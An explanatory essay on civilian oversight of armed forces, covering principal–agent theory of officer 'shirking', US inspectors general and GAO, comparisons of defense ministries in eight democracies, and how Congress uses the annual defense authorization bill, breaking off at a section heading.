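# Civilian Oversight Institutions over Armed Forces and How Well They Work

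## What civilian oversight of armed forces is and how to judge it

Civilian oversight of armed forces means that civilians outside the chain of command monitor, question and correct the military. Democracies usually divide this work among several bodies: a defense ministry under a civilian head, legislative committees, public auditors and, in some countries, an inspector general or military ombudsman. Oversight is needed because an army strong enough to defend a state is also strong enough to seize it. Even without seizing power, officers can stall, mislead civilian leaders or cover up what their troops have done. In *Right or Wrong?*, Peter Feaver (2025) says the central concern of civil–military relations theory is that a military must be able to defeat the state's enemies yet be obedient enough, and of the right size, not to become a threat itself.

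Delegation also makes oversight difficult. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes how the public in a republic delegates authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Officers know what a patrol did last night and what condition the tanks are in, while ministers and legislators know mostly what officers have reported. Political scientists treat this as a principal–agent problem, a model from economics in which a boss (the principal) depends on a worker (the agent) but cannot see everything the worker does. Feaver developed a military version, called agency theory, in *Armed Servants* (2003). *Agency Theory*, an essay on how far the model fits African states, compares officers to car mechanics. A car owner who cannot diagnose a fault must trust a mechanic who earns more from a bigger repair. Officers who dislike a mission can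 likewise exaggerate the threat or the cost. Feaver calls failing to do what civilians want "shirking", even when a general works day and night toward a goal that civilians did not choose.

Before departing from civilian wishes, officers in this model weigh the chance that civilians will find out and the chance that civilians will then punish them. Earlier principal–agent work took punishment for granted. Feaver did not, and it is easy to see why, since a president may well hesitate to fire a popular general in wartime. Put crudely, and leaving out the professional honor that Feaver also counts as a restraint, disobedience pays when

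G > p × q × S

where G is what officers gain by it, p the probability of discovery, q the probability of punishment after discovery, and S the cost of the punishment to them. If civilians discover half of all violations and punish one in five of those, an officer runs a one-in-ten risk of paying for any given violation. A good auditor can raise p. Raising q takes people who can fire, prosecute, block a promotion or withhold money.

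### Coups, policy and misconduct

Civilian control of an army can mean that the army stays out of power, that civilians decide defense policy, or that somebody catches wrongdoing in the ranks. A country can do well at one of these and badly at another.

The United States has gone two and a half centuries without a military coup. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), an essay on a history blog, attributes this to a bargain between society and its soldiers, and adds that laws restrain armed people only as far as they collectively agree to be restrained. If that is right, the absence of coups is evidence about norms, but only weak evidence on whether officials in Washington would notice an inflated contract or the abuse of a prisoner.

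Control of policy is subtler, and it is the kind of control that agency theory addresses. *Agency Theory* quotes the historian Richard Kohn, who asks whether civilians frame the alternatives and define the discussion as well as make the final choice. If generals write three options that all favor the same answer, a president who picks one of them has little control over the policy. Officers should still give advice, which is part of their job. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, did so when he told Congress that securing Iraq after an invasion could take several hundred thousand troops, far more than Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had in mind. Feaver argues that civilians have "the right to be wrong", so they may reject such advice even when it is correct.

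Misconduct includes fraud, waste, abuse of people and false reporting. A minister can have full control over strategy and budget and still know nothing about it. In *Overseen or Overlooked?*, Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman (2025) argue that presidents, prime ministers and defense secretaries are tempted to conceal problems or to use the military in controversial ways, and that civilian control is therefore too important to leave to the executive. An obedient military would help them do either, so some overseers need to be outside the government of the day.

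### Who does the watching

The American system has five main parts.

| Body | Part in controlling the armed forces | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| President | Commander in chief; nominates the secretary of defense and other senior leaders | Voters; Congress for money and legal authority |
| Secretary of defense | Civilian head of the Department of Defense | The president; Congress at hearings |
| Congress | Declares war, writes military law, provides the money; the Senate confirms senior civilians and officers | Voters |
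| Inspector general of the department | Audits and investigates from inside | The secretary and Congress |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits from outside | Congress |

The US Constitution deliberately divides authority over the armed forces. R Street's *War Powers*, a think-tank paper, points out that the president commands the forces while Article I gives Congress the power to declare war. The Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, has a budget of about $900 billion a year and nearly three million employees. Under the secretary, civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force organize, train and equip the troops, and combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of a region or function, direct operations.

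In Congress, the armed services committees write the yearly authorization law, which sets military policy and permits programs, and the appropriations committees provide money for stated purposes and a limited time. Congress relies on inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for information. An inspector general works inside a department, reads its records, subpoenas documents and takes complaints from its staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) stresses that inspectors general may only recommend corrective action, which others must then take. Twice a year they report to the head of the department, who may add comments but must send the report to Congress unaltered. GAO is part of the legislative branch and does most of its audits because a committee requests them or a statute requires them.

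Other democracies add an ombudsman, an official outside the chain of command who receives complaints from service members and reports on them. Germany's ombudsman, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, reports to the defense committee of the national parliament, the Bundestag.

### Routine and alarm-driven monitoring

All of these bodies have far too few people to watch everything they oversee. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two ways of coping. In "police patrol" oversight, or routine monitoring, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, on their own initiative, to find violations and, they hope, discourage them. In "fire alarm" oversight, or alarm-driven monitoring, legislators set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine official decisions and complain, and then respond to the complaints.

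*Called to Testify*, a study of witnesses before the House Armed Services Committee, gives military examples of both routine and alarm-driven oversight. Combatant commanders testify every year about threats and shortages in their regions, whether or not anything has gone wrong. At one such hearing in March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, the outgoing Indo-Pacific commander, told senators that the Chinese threat to Taiwan would be manifest within six years, and defense analysts argued for years about the "Davidson window". Congress calls alarm-driven hearings after whistleblowers or reporters have exposed a problem, as it did over American troops' poor protection against roadside bombs in Iraq.

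McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress ran few patrols because it had found a method that took less of its own time and effort, not because it had abandoned its duty, as critics had concluded. Other people do the looking, and officials who expect a complaint may behave better in advance. But how well this works depends a good deal on who is in a position to complain. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe how alarms can mislead. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. For example, a soldier whose medical claim is rejected writes to Congress, while an overpaid contractor does not. A complainant with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. Overseers can also easily dismiss an alarm as fake if it is hard to verify.

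Oversight that relies on alarms, or complaints from people who see a problem, is hard to apply to armed forces. The complainants in the 1984 article are mostly members of the public, whereas the best witnesses to military wrongdoing often serve under the people they would accuse and risk reprisal (punishment for making a protected report). Secrecy also leaves fewer witnesses and stops outsiders from checking their allegations. Alarms probably work tolerably well for bad housing or unpaid allowances, which thousands of families see, and badly for a classified program that a few dozen people know about. Routine checks matter most where so few people can raise an alarm. Inspectors general can provide both kinds of oversight, since they plan their own audits and also take complaints.

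### Four questions to ask of any overseer

The existence of a committee or an auditor on paper is weak evidence that oversight works. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald, the three political scientists who also wrote *Overseen or Overlooked?*, offer a usable test in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*. They ask whether a legislature has information, is willing to engage in oversight, and can use what it learns in ways that get the attention of the military and the executive. Among the fifteen democracies they compared, only Germany's parliament matched the US Congress by that standard.

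To get information, overseers need security clearances, expert staff and the power to compel documents and witnesses. Scholars disagree over how much of officers' information advantage these can remove. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) write that some scholars assume experts in government will systematically mislead legislators, while others assume oversight is enough to solve this problem. Neither assumption looks safe as a general rule. How much of the advantage overseers can remove surely depends on their staff, the degree of secrecy and the subject.

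Legislators with access to military information may still lack the will to oversee the armed forces, and more access can even make oversight less appealing. Lagassé and Saideman argue that in Canada, opposition parties seeking votes would rather criticize the government publicly than be well-informed monitors who must keep secrets. A member who accepts a classified briefing may lose the freedom to criticize. In the United States, party matters too. General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has said that senators treat military leaders more kindly when the senators' own party holds the White House.

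Influence, the q in the inequality above, turns a finding into a consequence. Congress can cut a budget line, change the law or refuse a promotion. Inspectors general and GAO must rely on the secretary or Congress for influence, so a superb audit can provide good information but have almost no effect if its recipients do not care.

The three-part test does not cover threats to the overseer itself, so it needs a fourth question about who can remove the overseer or cut its funding. US law protects some overseers much more than others. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term and so has no reappointment to seek. The Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only for cause and only with the written agreement of seven of the nine presidentially appointed postal governors. The Department of Defense inspector general has a separate budget account, which makes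 it harder to cut the office's funding unnoticed, but the president can dismiss the inspector general after giving Congress written reasons 30 days ahead. The Congressional Research Service records that President Trump removed a number of inspectors general in 2025 without giving that notice. The secretary of defense can also halt the Department of Defense inspector general's audits or investigations on certain grounds, including national security.

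Legislatures can weaken their own oversight without firing anyone if they don't increase committee funding as the departments they oversee grow. R Street found that funding for the four House committees that deal with foreign and military affairs had stayed roughly flat since 2001, while funding for the Departments of Defense and State had grown by more than 60 percent.

### Why success is hard to measure

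The best result of oversight is preventing misconduct, but prevented misconduct can't be counted. If a colonel decides against hiding a failed weapons test because a committee might ask about it, there is no case file. Saideman and colleagues tried to measure this deterrence by asking officers whether they thought about the legislature when they made decisions. Most said no or not much. Officers may have reasons to understate the legislature's influence, but it is not obvious how to measure deterrence better.

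Counts of detected cases are also ambiguous, because they depend on both how much wrongdoing occurs and how much of it investigators detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that troops commit 1,000 thefts of equipment a year and investigators detect 10 percent of them, so the record shows 100. A new hotline then raises detection to 25 percent and deters some thieves, so thefts fall to 800. The record now shows 200 thefts, twice as many as before, even though theft has fallen by a fifth. A falling count is ambiguous too, since it could mean that troops are stealing less or that investigators are detecting less.

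Famous scandals are a poor substitute for statistics because they are a biased sample. They are the cases in which somebody kept a photograph, a reporter got interested or a soldier decided to talk. Comparing them can show which channels brought known abuses to light, but not what share of all misconduct overseers detect, because the sample leaves out the misconduct that every overseer missed.

Oversight activity is easier to count than its effects, but it is weaker evidence that oversight works. The House Armed Services Committee heard 833 witnesses in 1985–86 and 481 in 2001–02, according to *Called to Testify*, but this does not show that oversight weakened by two-fifths. Counts also depend on how oversight is defined. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had previously considered.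 Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, though this claim is about the executive branch in general rather than the military.

That leaves four kinds of partial evidence. The number of cases found shows that an overseer can detect something, but only if we also know roughly how hard anyone was looking. Delay to discovery, the time between the start of misconduct and an outside overseer learning of it, is harder to manipulate but can be measured only for cases that came to light. The share of recommendations carried out shows whether anyone acted, and GAO publishes a database of those still open, but a high share may just mean that the auditors asked for easy things. A change of policy is the most convincing evidence when the steps leading to it are visible. In 2014 journalists and an inspector general reported long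 waits for care at hospitals for American veterans, and deaths among those waiting. Congress investigated and passed a law on the problem that same year. Oversight rarely leads to change so directly, and an overseer deserves little credit for a change that officials had planned before anyone questioned them.

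## Civilian staff and authority in defense ministries

Unlike legislators and auditors, who watch the armed forces from outside, a defense ministry gives them orders. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*, the introduction to a journal issue on defense ministries, describes the ministry as a buffer between the head of government and the commanders, which keeps the generals' views from displacing all others. Such ministries are fairly recent. The United States and India set theirs up in 1947, France in 1948 and Britain in 1964.

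### From an elected leader's aims to military action

The work starts with strategic guidance, a written statement of what the forces should prepare to do. At the Pentagon, the civilian under secretary for policy writes the Defense Planning Guidance, and a cost office under the secretary sets financial limits. Civilians can change which threats the forces prepare for and which they accept as risks. If civilians write vague guidance or none, officers make these choices themselves. Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey (2019), in *Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned*, found this in several of the ministries they compared. Israel's armed forces set their own strategic objectives. India's military developed its own doctrine, Cold Start, which lets regional commanders near the Pakistani border decide when and how far to escalate.

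Officers write the war plans, and civilians review them. In the United States, the under secretary for policy helps the secretary write guidance for these plans and check the finished versions. A reviewer can send a plan back because it needs bases that an ally will not lend, or because it calls for an invasion when the president wanted a limited strike. Reviewers need information from the military to do this, but Polish officers often kept important data from the ministry's civilians, whose own job was "non-military planning". One scholar who had spent time in the directorate responsible for non-military planning could not say what it was.

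Control of the budget is probably civilian officials' strongest means of control, since a service can ignore a strategy paper more easily than a lack of funding. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) describes the American process. The services and defense agencies propose programs for the next five years, the cost office reviews and changes them, and the department's request goes to Congress as part of the president's budget. Planning, programming and budgeting together take about two and a half years. But the organizations that propose a program also supply most of the figures about it. Officials whom GAO asked about planning cuts to their civilian staff said that Pentagon leaders typically saw only the results of the analysis. A service that loses an argument within the Pentagon can also appeal to sympathetic members of Congress.

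In procurement, civilians can cancel a weapon, delay it or buy fewer. But officers usually start the process by defining what the weapon must be able to do, and if they define this narrowly enough, they settle the choice before a civilian sees it. Civilian influence also depends on who holds the procurement posts. In Spain in 2018, an officer headed the directorate for infrastructure and equipment, although a civilian could have held the job.

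Ministers can also choose and remove senior officers, though in the United States the Senate must confirm the replacements. By September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired or forced out senior officers across nearly every service, according to Basu (2026), in *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control*. In the agency model, dismissals raise q, the probability of punishment, for officers who resist policy. They may also lead the remaining officers to withhold bad news, which would leave the minister less informed. A minister also cannot easily avoid the officer corps's influence when filling a vacancy, because every candidate has spent a career winning promotion from other officers.

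Officers with direct access to the head of government can skip all of these steps. Israel's defense ministry sits alongside the general staff rather than above it, and the armed forces present their own plans to the cabinet without the defense minister's permission. In Poland, one line of authority runs from the president to the forces and another from the prime minister through the defense minister. The military has played the two off against each other.

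### The secretary's office and the Joint Staff

The Pentagon has separate civilian and military headquarters staffs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense makes policy and reviews budgets. The Joint Staff, made up mostly of officers, plans operations and supports the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who are the heads of the services and their chairman. In *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, a dissertation on ministries in Brazil, France and the United States, Alves Pimenta (2023) counted 25 leaders in the secretary's office in 2022, all civilians, and 29 in the Joint Chiefs' organization, 28 of them officers. A secretary who distrusts a military proposal can therefore ask the civilian staff about it.

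Congress built this arrangement in stages. In 1949 it turned the secretary's special assistants into assistant secretaries with duties fixed in law, and the U.S. Code now provides for 19 of them, all appointed from civilian life. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary, but gave the chairman no command over troops. Orders go from the president to the secretary, then to the combatant commanders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* points out that the president and the secretary are the only civilians in that chain.

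The size of an official's staff matters as well as their title. One of the 19 assistant secretaries oversees special operations forces, the units that carry out raids and other secret missions. Myers (2026) reported in *The civilian office overseeing special operations forces could get $45 million budget* that Hegseth's proposed changes could also bring the office to 100 staff, if Congress agrees.

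Because the secretary has so much authority, Congress has tried to keep recently retired officers out of the job. Section 113 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires generals and admirals to wait ten years after active duty, and lower-ranking officers seven. It covers only commissioned officers of the regular forces, so Hegseth, a former National Guard officer, needed no exemption. The National Security Act of 1947 originally set the wait at ten years for all ranks. In 2008 Congress cut it to seven and extended the rule to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Restrictions Relating to Prior Military Service of the Secretary of Defense*. Congress has since restored the ten-year wait for generals and admirals, though many accounts still give seven years for all ranks.

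Congress has waived the rule three times. George Marshall was still on active duty when President Truman asked for an exemption in September 1950. James Mattis had retired in 2013 and took office in 2017. Lloyd Austin had left the Army in 2016, and Congress approved his waiver on January 21, 2021 (Everstine 2021, *Congress Approves Waiver for Austin to Become SECDEF*). In Senate testimony that month, McInnis (2021) noted that Marshall and Mattis were the only earlier exceptions. After Marshall, Congress made no exception for 67 years, then made two within about four years. The rule has not stopped any of the three generals for whom presidents sought a waiver, but it forces a president to defend the choice in public and win a vote in both chambers, which may discourage some nominations before they become public.

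Some critics think that power has drifted to the Joint Staff. In the 2026 opinion article *Hegseth's Pentagon Reshuffle Makes Little Operational Difference*, Cropsey argues that Hegseth's dismissal of General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, during the war with Iran had no effect on operations because the Joint Staff and the combatant commands now do the planning that the services once did. Cropsey adds that the best officers seek Joint Staff posts because those lead to promotion, and that the president receives one set of military options where there might have been several competing ones. Cropsey wants Congress to let the service chiefs advise the president directly and to return authority over budgets to the services.

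The loss of competing options is a serious worry, and it recalls Kohn's question about who frames the alternatives. But Cropsey, a former naval officer and deputy under secretary of the Navy, mainly shows that the Joint Staff has gained power relative to the services, not relative to the secretary's civilians. His article also calls the chairman the president's sole military adviser, but by law the chairman is the principal adviser and the other chiefs may advise too. Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, reported that in October 2026 Hegseth removed the Joint Staff's head of strategy, plans and policy, Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia. Sylvia's predecessor had lost the same post a little more than a year earlier, after months of reported clashes with Hegseth. The secretary's power to remove such officers fits badly with the idea of a dominant Joint Staff. But to get competing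 plans, the secretary also needs civilians who can draft them, or at least see what is missing from the Joint Staff's plan.

### Eight ministries compared

Pion-Berlin and colleagues tested the common scholarly view that established democracy, a serious foreign threat and NATO membership each encourage civilian control. They chose five democracies that should therefore have had strong civilian control: Israel, India and Taiwan, which face dangerous neighbors, and Spain and Poland, which belong to NATO. They compared these with the United States, Britain and France, which have long had a reputation for strong control. They collected biographies of ministry leaders, from deputy ministers down to department heads, using official websites, government gazettes, the press and LinkedIn, and surveyed country experts by email.

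They also scored each ministry on six signs of strength: a place in a single chain of command, a civilian minister, mostly civilian leadership, a role in defense planning, civilians who give the military strategic guidance, and civilians with enough education in defense. The shares in the table leave out posts reserved for officers, such as chief of staff.

| Country | Civilian share of leadership posts | Signs of strength, out of six |
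|---|---|---|
| Israel | 29% | 1 |
| Taiwan | 29% | 2 |
| Spain | 50% | 3 |
| Poland | 68% | 1 |
| India | 89% | 3 |
| United States | 67% | 5 |
| France | 90% | 6 |
| Britain | 100% | 6 |

The share of civilians among ministers varied similarly. Since the move to democracy, 88 percent of Taiwan's defense ministers had been active or retired officers, as had 67 percent of Israel's. Spain and India had appointed only civilians, and 85 percent of Poland's ministers were civilians. The United States missed a perfect score because Mattis, a retired general, was secretary at the time.

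The study gives the average civilian share in the three benchmark countries as 87 percent, although its country figures average closer to 86. The shares vary widely around that average. The American share is slightly below Poland's, and India's is almost the same as France's. Poland's is probably too high, since experts said that many of its listed civilians were officers who had retired or merely changed into suits. Counts also depend on who is classed as a civilian. For American defense leaders in 2018, Alves Pimenta's figures add up to 74 civilians and 44 officers, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues, who class retired officers as military, found 60 and 67. The American ministry is a model and the Indian one is not, but headcounts alone do not show this because most of the difference lies in what the civilians know and do.

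Pion-Berlin and colleagues blame a shortage of civilian expertise. NATO presses new members hard on military readiness, but its demands for civilian control are vague and carry no penalty, so governments train their officers and neglect civilian training. Countries under threat feel they have no time to wait for civilians to learn. Both new NATO members and countries under threat give ministry posts to officers, who gain more experience until civilians can hardly catch up. The United States avoided this by investing early in civilian expertise on nuclear weapons, and by the early 1960s it had a team of civilian strategists willing to overrule generals.

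In Israel, Poland and Taiwan, the failure to establish civilian-run defense ministries seems to lie mostly in hiring rather than a shortage of experts, and more university courses would do little to fix it. Israel has many civilian experts. Civilians made up 56 percent of the researchers at Tel Aviv's Institute for National Security Studies, yet none of them had ever held a ministry post. Poland's universities and think tanks also produce good analysts, but the ministry pays civilians less than officers and demands more qualifications from them. In Taiwan, the civil service blocked an attempt to bring in better-trained people.

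India fits the theory only in part. Its defense officials come from the general civil service, whose exams test general knowledge, English and mathematics, and the ministry gives the forces almost no strategic guidance. As the theory predicts, Indian civilians have lost influence over military plans because they lack expertise, but they have kept their posts. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control* summarizes the work of Anit Mukherjee, who calls the result "strong, but uninformed bureaucratic control". India responded by creating a new department inside the ministry, staffed entirely by officers.

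Expertise seems to explain whether civilians have real influence better than it explains who holds the jobs. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since officers who already dominate a ministry have little reason to recruit civilian rivals. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe their historical evidence as clues and ask for more research. A sample of eight countries, three of them chosen for their good reputation, cannot settle the question.

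### Civilian staff as a second agent

In Feaver's agency theory, a ministry's civilian staff are an extension of the political leader, who is the principal. Alves Pimenta treats them as a second agent, with their own interests and knowledge. When a competent civilian staff reports on the same mission, officers who want to exaggerate its cost must persuade the civilians to join in the lie. This raises the chance of discovery, which is p in the agency model.

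The arrangement can fail in two ways. Civilians and officers who work together for years may come to trust each other more than they trust the minister, and then agree on what to report. Or they may compete so bitterly that each side misleads the minister about the other.

Using archives and interviews, Alves Pimenta found only one real agent in Brazil, whose defense ministry dates from 1999. The ministry's civilians had little job security and little training, in some recent cases only a single day, and officers ran most units. France recruits civilians by competition and trains them for its ministry, while the United States hires people with experience in government, universities or industry. Both methods produced staff who could contradict an officer with some authority.

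The best American evidence that civilian staff are a separate agent, not mere extensions of the president, is their resistance to a reorganization under President Carter. With Carter's support, Defense Secretary Harold Brown tried to reduce the number of offices in the department and centralize their work. The staff ended up moving offices around more than they cut them. The case also shows a drawback of an independent staff, since it can defeat a secretary who has the authority of an elected president. The model remains largely untested where civilians and officers are rivals. Alves Pimenta found mostly cooperation in both France and the United States, and left the study of open conflict between the agents to later research.

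### The loss of 78,000 civilians in 2025

By GAO's count, the Department of Defense's civilian workforce fell from 793,155 on January 1, 2025 to 714,780 a year later. The 9.9 percent drop exceeded the 5 to 8 percent cut the department had expected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's stated aims were to streamline operations, strengthen readiness and put critical missions first. About 46,000 people left under deferred resignation programs, which paid most of them to stay at home until an agreed departure date. A hiring freeze prevented roughly 59,000 hires that the department would have made in a normal year.

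US law forbids the defense secretary to reduce planned civilian staffing without first analyzing the effects on seven areas, including workload, readiness and stress on the troops. Officials told GAO that this law covered the resignation programs but not the freeze. GAO examined twelve parts of the department and found that they had not consistently done or documented the analysis. Time was short and some of the data were bad. About 550 Army employees on the list of people resigning said they had never meant to apply. Secretary Hegseth had directed that exemptions from the department's own resignation program should be rare. The agency that audits defense contracts did not ask to exempt its auditors, because they made up too much of its workforce for such an exemption to count as rare.

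This evidence does not prove that the cuts did harm. Eight of the twelve organizations reported measurable benefits, and nine reported problems such as strained capacity. GAO criticized the department for cutting first and having no plan to learn what happened. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* reported that officials accepted GAO's recommendation to collect the lessons but did not say whether they would do it. Congress has since extended the requirement for analysis to cuts of 50 or more jobs made outside the normal budget process.

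The total number of defense civilians is a weak measure of civilian control because most of them repair ships, treat patients, teach children or pay bills. In September 2025 the department's schools employed almost 14,000 of them and its grocery stores more than 10,000. Pion-Berlin and colleagues counted only 60 civilians in top American posts in 2018 and classed 37 of those posts as strategic. Even with their analysts, these officials are a tiny fraction of the workforce. Closing a hospital could therefore reduce the total more than cutting half the policy office's reviewers of war plans, yet leave the review of those plans unaffected. The loss of contract auditors is a clearer threat to oversight because their whole job is to check spending.

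### Unqualified, partisan or loyal to the leader

A civilian in a defense ministry may know little about defense, owe the job to a political party, or put the minister's interests ahead of the public's. Ignorance of defense can do serious harm, as it has in India, but hiring and training can reduce that ignorance.

Partisanship is harder to deal with. Political appointees respond quickly to an elected government, but their jobs depend on pleasing it. Career staff with secure posts can give unwelcome advice, but Brown found that they can also gradually weaken a legitimate order. In Alves Pimenta's comparison of three countries, Brazil relied most on political appointees, followed by the United States and then France. A mix of appointees and career staff is probably sensible, though nobody has shown what the right proportion is.

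Loyalty to the leader is mostly what civilian jobs at the Pentagon require, because voters choose the president and these staff exist partly to see that the armed forces carry out the president's policy. But a loyal and capable staff can help leaders conceal things, and neither better recruitment nor a longer waiting period for generals solves that. After Sylvia's dismissal, an anonymous source told ABC News that the reason was a lack of confidence, while an official told CBS News (*Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner*) that it was leaks to the media. The secretary's subordinates are badly placed to find out which account is true, but a congressional committee can call the secretary to a hearing and ask.

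## Legislative committees and the annual defense bill

A U.S. congressional committee that gets a poor answer from the secretary of defense can write its demand into law, usually in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Before then, the armed services committees gave broad, open-ended permission to buy weapons and left most of the detail to the appropriations committees. A 1959 law required specific permission for aircraft, missiles and ships, and Congress later extended the requirement to research, troop numbers and most other large items.

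### One year of the bill

The president's budget request reaches Congress in late winter or spring. Service chiefs and combatant commanders then testify at posture hearings about the condition and needs of their forces. In late spring or summer, each armed services committee holds a markup, where members propose and vote on amendments. The House committee's markup for fiscal 2027 took 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). Committees also publish "items of special interest" to send questions and requests to the Pentagon without changing the law.

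The bill for fiscal 2026 took a fairly normal course. Shane (2025) reported in *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms* that both committees had approved drafts by mid-July 2025. The Senate passed its version in October by 77 votes to 20. Because the two chambers pass different texts, senior committee members negotiate a single one, mostly in private. Other members then get a few days to read a very long compromise, which they can accept or reject but not amend. The House passed the compromise in December by 312 to 112, the Senate followed, and President Trump signed it on December 18, eleven weeks after the fiscal year had begun.

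After the president signs the act, Pentagon staff start writing the reports it requires. Some arrive in time for the next round of posture hearings, but many arrive late.

### Why a bill that always passes gives Congress leverage

A president cannot strike out one clause of the annual defense bill and sign the rest. Vetoing the whole bill holds up new military construction and lets many bonuses for troops lapse, since Congress renews these bonuses a year at a time. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, partly because it required new names for bases that honored Confederate officers. Both chambers overrode the veto with well over the two-thirds they needed. Presidents more often sign the bill and issue a statement objecting to parts of it.

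Members also attach measures that might fail on their own. The Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) lists one that gives federal survivor benefits to the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers. A Senate version of the 2027 bill included language on wind power permits, according to Picon's *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language* (2026).

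Committees have several ways to use this leverage, along with two powers, confirmation and subpoena, that do not depend on the bill.

| Tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Orders the Pentagon to act | New rules for buying weapons, in the 2026 act |
| Prohibition | Bars an action, or spending on it | No cut below 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless officials certify to Congress that it is justified, in the 2026 act |
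| Reporting duty | Requires a document by a set date | The Pentagon's yearly public report on China's military |
| Withheld money | Blocks part of a budget until officials deliver something | A quarter of the travel budget of the secretary's office, in the 2026 act |
| Confirmation | Lets the Senate reject or delay nominees | Senator Tommy Tuberville's hold on promotions in 2023 |
| Subpoena | Compels testimony or documents | Senator John McCain's threat to use one after an ambush in Niger in 2017 |

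Withholding money is a clever way to get overdue information because it penalizes the officials causing the delay. Otherwise, a committee waiting for a late report can do little except ask again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office could get its full travel budget for 2026 only after the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of American strikes on alleged drug boats, along with some overdue documents.

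Confirming promotions is a cruder oversight tool than the defense bill. The Senate normally approves hundreds of promotions at once by unanimous consent, so one senator who objects can force separate votes that the chamber has no time to hold. Senator Tommy Tuberville did this for most of 2023, delaying more than 400 promotions to protest a Pentagon policy of paying travel costs for troops who sought abortions. The delays mainly hurt officers who had not made the policy. Saideman and colleagues note that Tuberville was not trying to correct military misbehavior that oversight had uncovered. He dropped nearly all of the holds that December, but the Pentagon kept the policy until January 2025, after the presidency had changed hands.

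Subpoenas are weaker than they appear. The majority party controls them, and if an official refuses to comply, the Justice Department, which is part of the same executive branch as the Pentagon, decides whether to prosecute.

### The Goldwater–Nichols Act

Congress's best-known victory over the Pentagon is the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986, which the committees passed separately from the annual defense bill. It gave more power to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders, and less to the individual services, which had been planning and fighting with too little coordination. In April 1980, several services that had hardly trained together tried to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the mission ended with eight deaths in the desert. During the 1983 invasion of Grenada, Army troops struggled to reach Navy ships by radio.

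In February 1982, General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the House committee that the system did not work and that he had failed to fix it from within. The House passed reform bills over the next few years, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and most service leaders opposed a major reorganization. The Navy's leaders were the most determined opponents. Barry Goldwater and Sam Nunn, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate committee, had their staff write a 645-page study of what was wrong. After the study came out in October 1985, the Pentagon could no longer treat the criticism as the complaint of one retired general.

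President Reagan had meanwhile appointed a commission under David Packard, a former deputy defense secretary, which recommended similar changes in February 1986. Reagan accepted most of them that April. The Senate passed its bill 95 to 0 in May, and Reagan signed the final version in October. Besides changing the chain of command, the law normally required officers to serve in a joint post, outside their own service, before becoming generals or admirals, so the services could no longer keep their most ambitious officers entirely in their own posts.

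Reforming sexual assault prosecution took even longer. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in 2013 that military prosecutors, instead of commanders, should decide which cases went to trial. The service chiefs objected. Congress made the change for sexual assault and some other serious crimes in the authorization act of December 2021, after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed it.

Both cases show that committees can defeat the uniformed leadership on an issue it cares about. They are weaker evidence that Congress can defeat a united executive, since Reagan and Austin each came to support the reforms before the final votes. The committees kept the proposals under consideration for years and gathered evidence, so a bill was ready when the politics changed.

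### American troops in Niger

On October 4, 2017, militants ambushed an American patrol near the village of Tongo Tongo in Niger and killed four soldiers. The United States had about 800 troops in the country. Lindsey Graham, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said on television that he had not known there were a thousand troops there. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had not known either. John McCain, the committee's chairman, complained that the administration was slow to explain the ambush and said it might take a subpoena to get answers.

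But the executive had met its duty to report the deployment to Congress. President Obama reported sending troops to Niger in 2013, and in June 2017 President Trump reported about 645 troops there in his regular letter to Congress on forces abroad. The authorization act for fiscal 2016 also permitted $50 million for an airfield and base camp at Agadez. Members of Graham's committee had missed what the executive reported, and had approved a base in a country where they did not know so many Americans were serving.

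Congress knew much less about what the troops were doing. The letters described the mission in a few general phrases and gave no indication that small teams were going out after militant leaders. The military's own investigation found that officers had misdescribed the patrol's purpose in the plan they submitted for approval, so even a diligent reader at headquarters could have been misled. More reports to Congress would not have fixed that, because the reports depend on what units tell their superiors. Staff visits and pointed questions at posture hearings might have helped more.

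### Who testifies to the House committee

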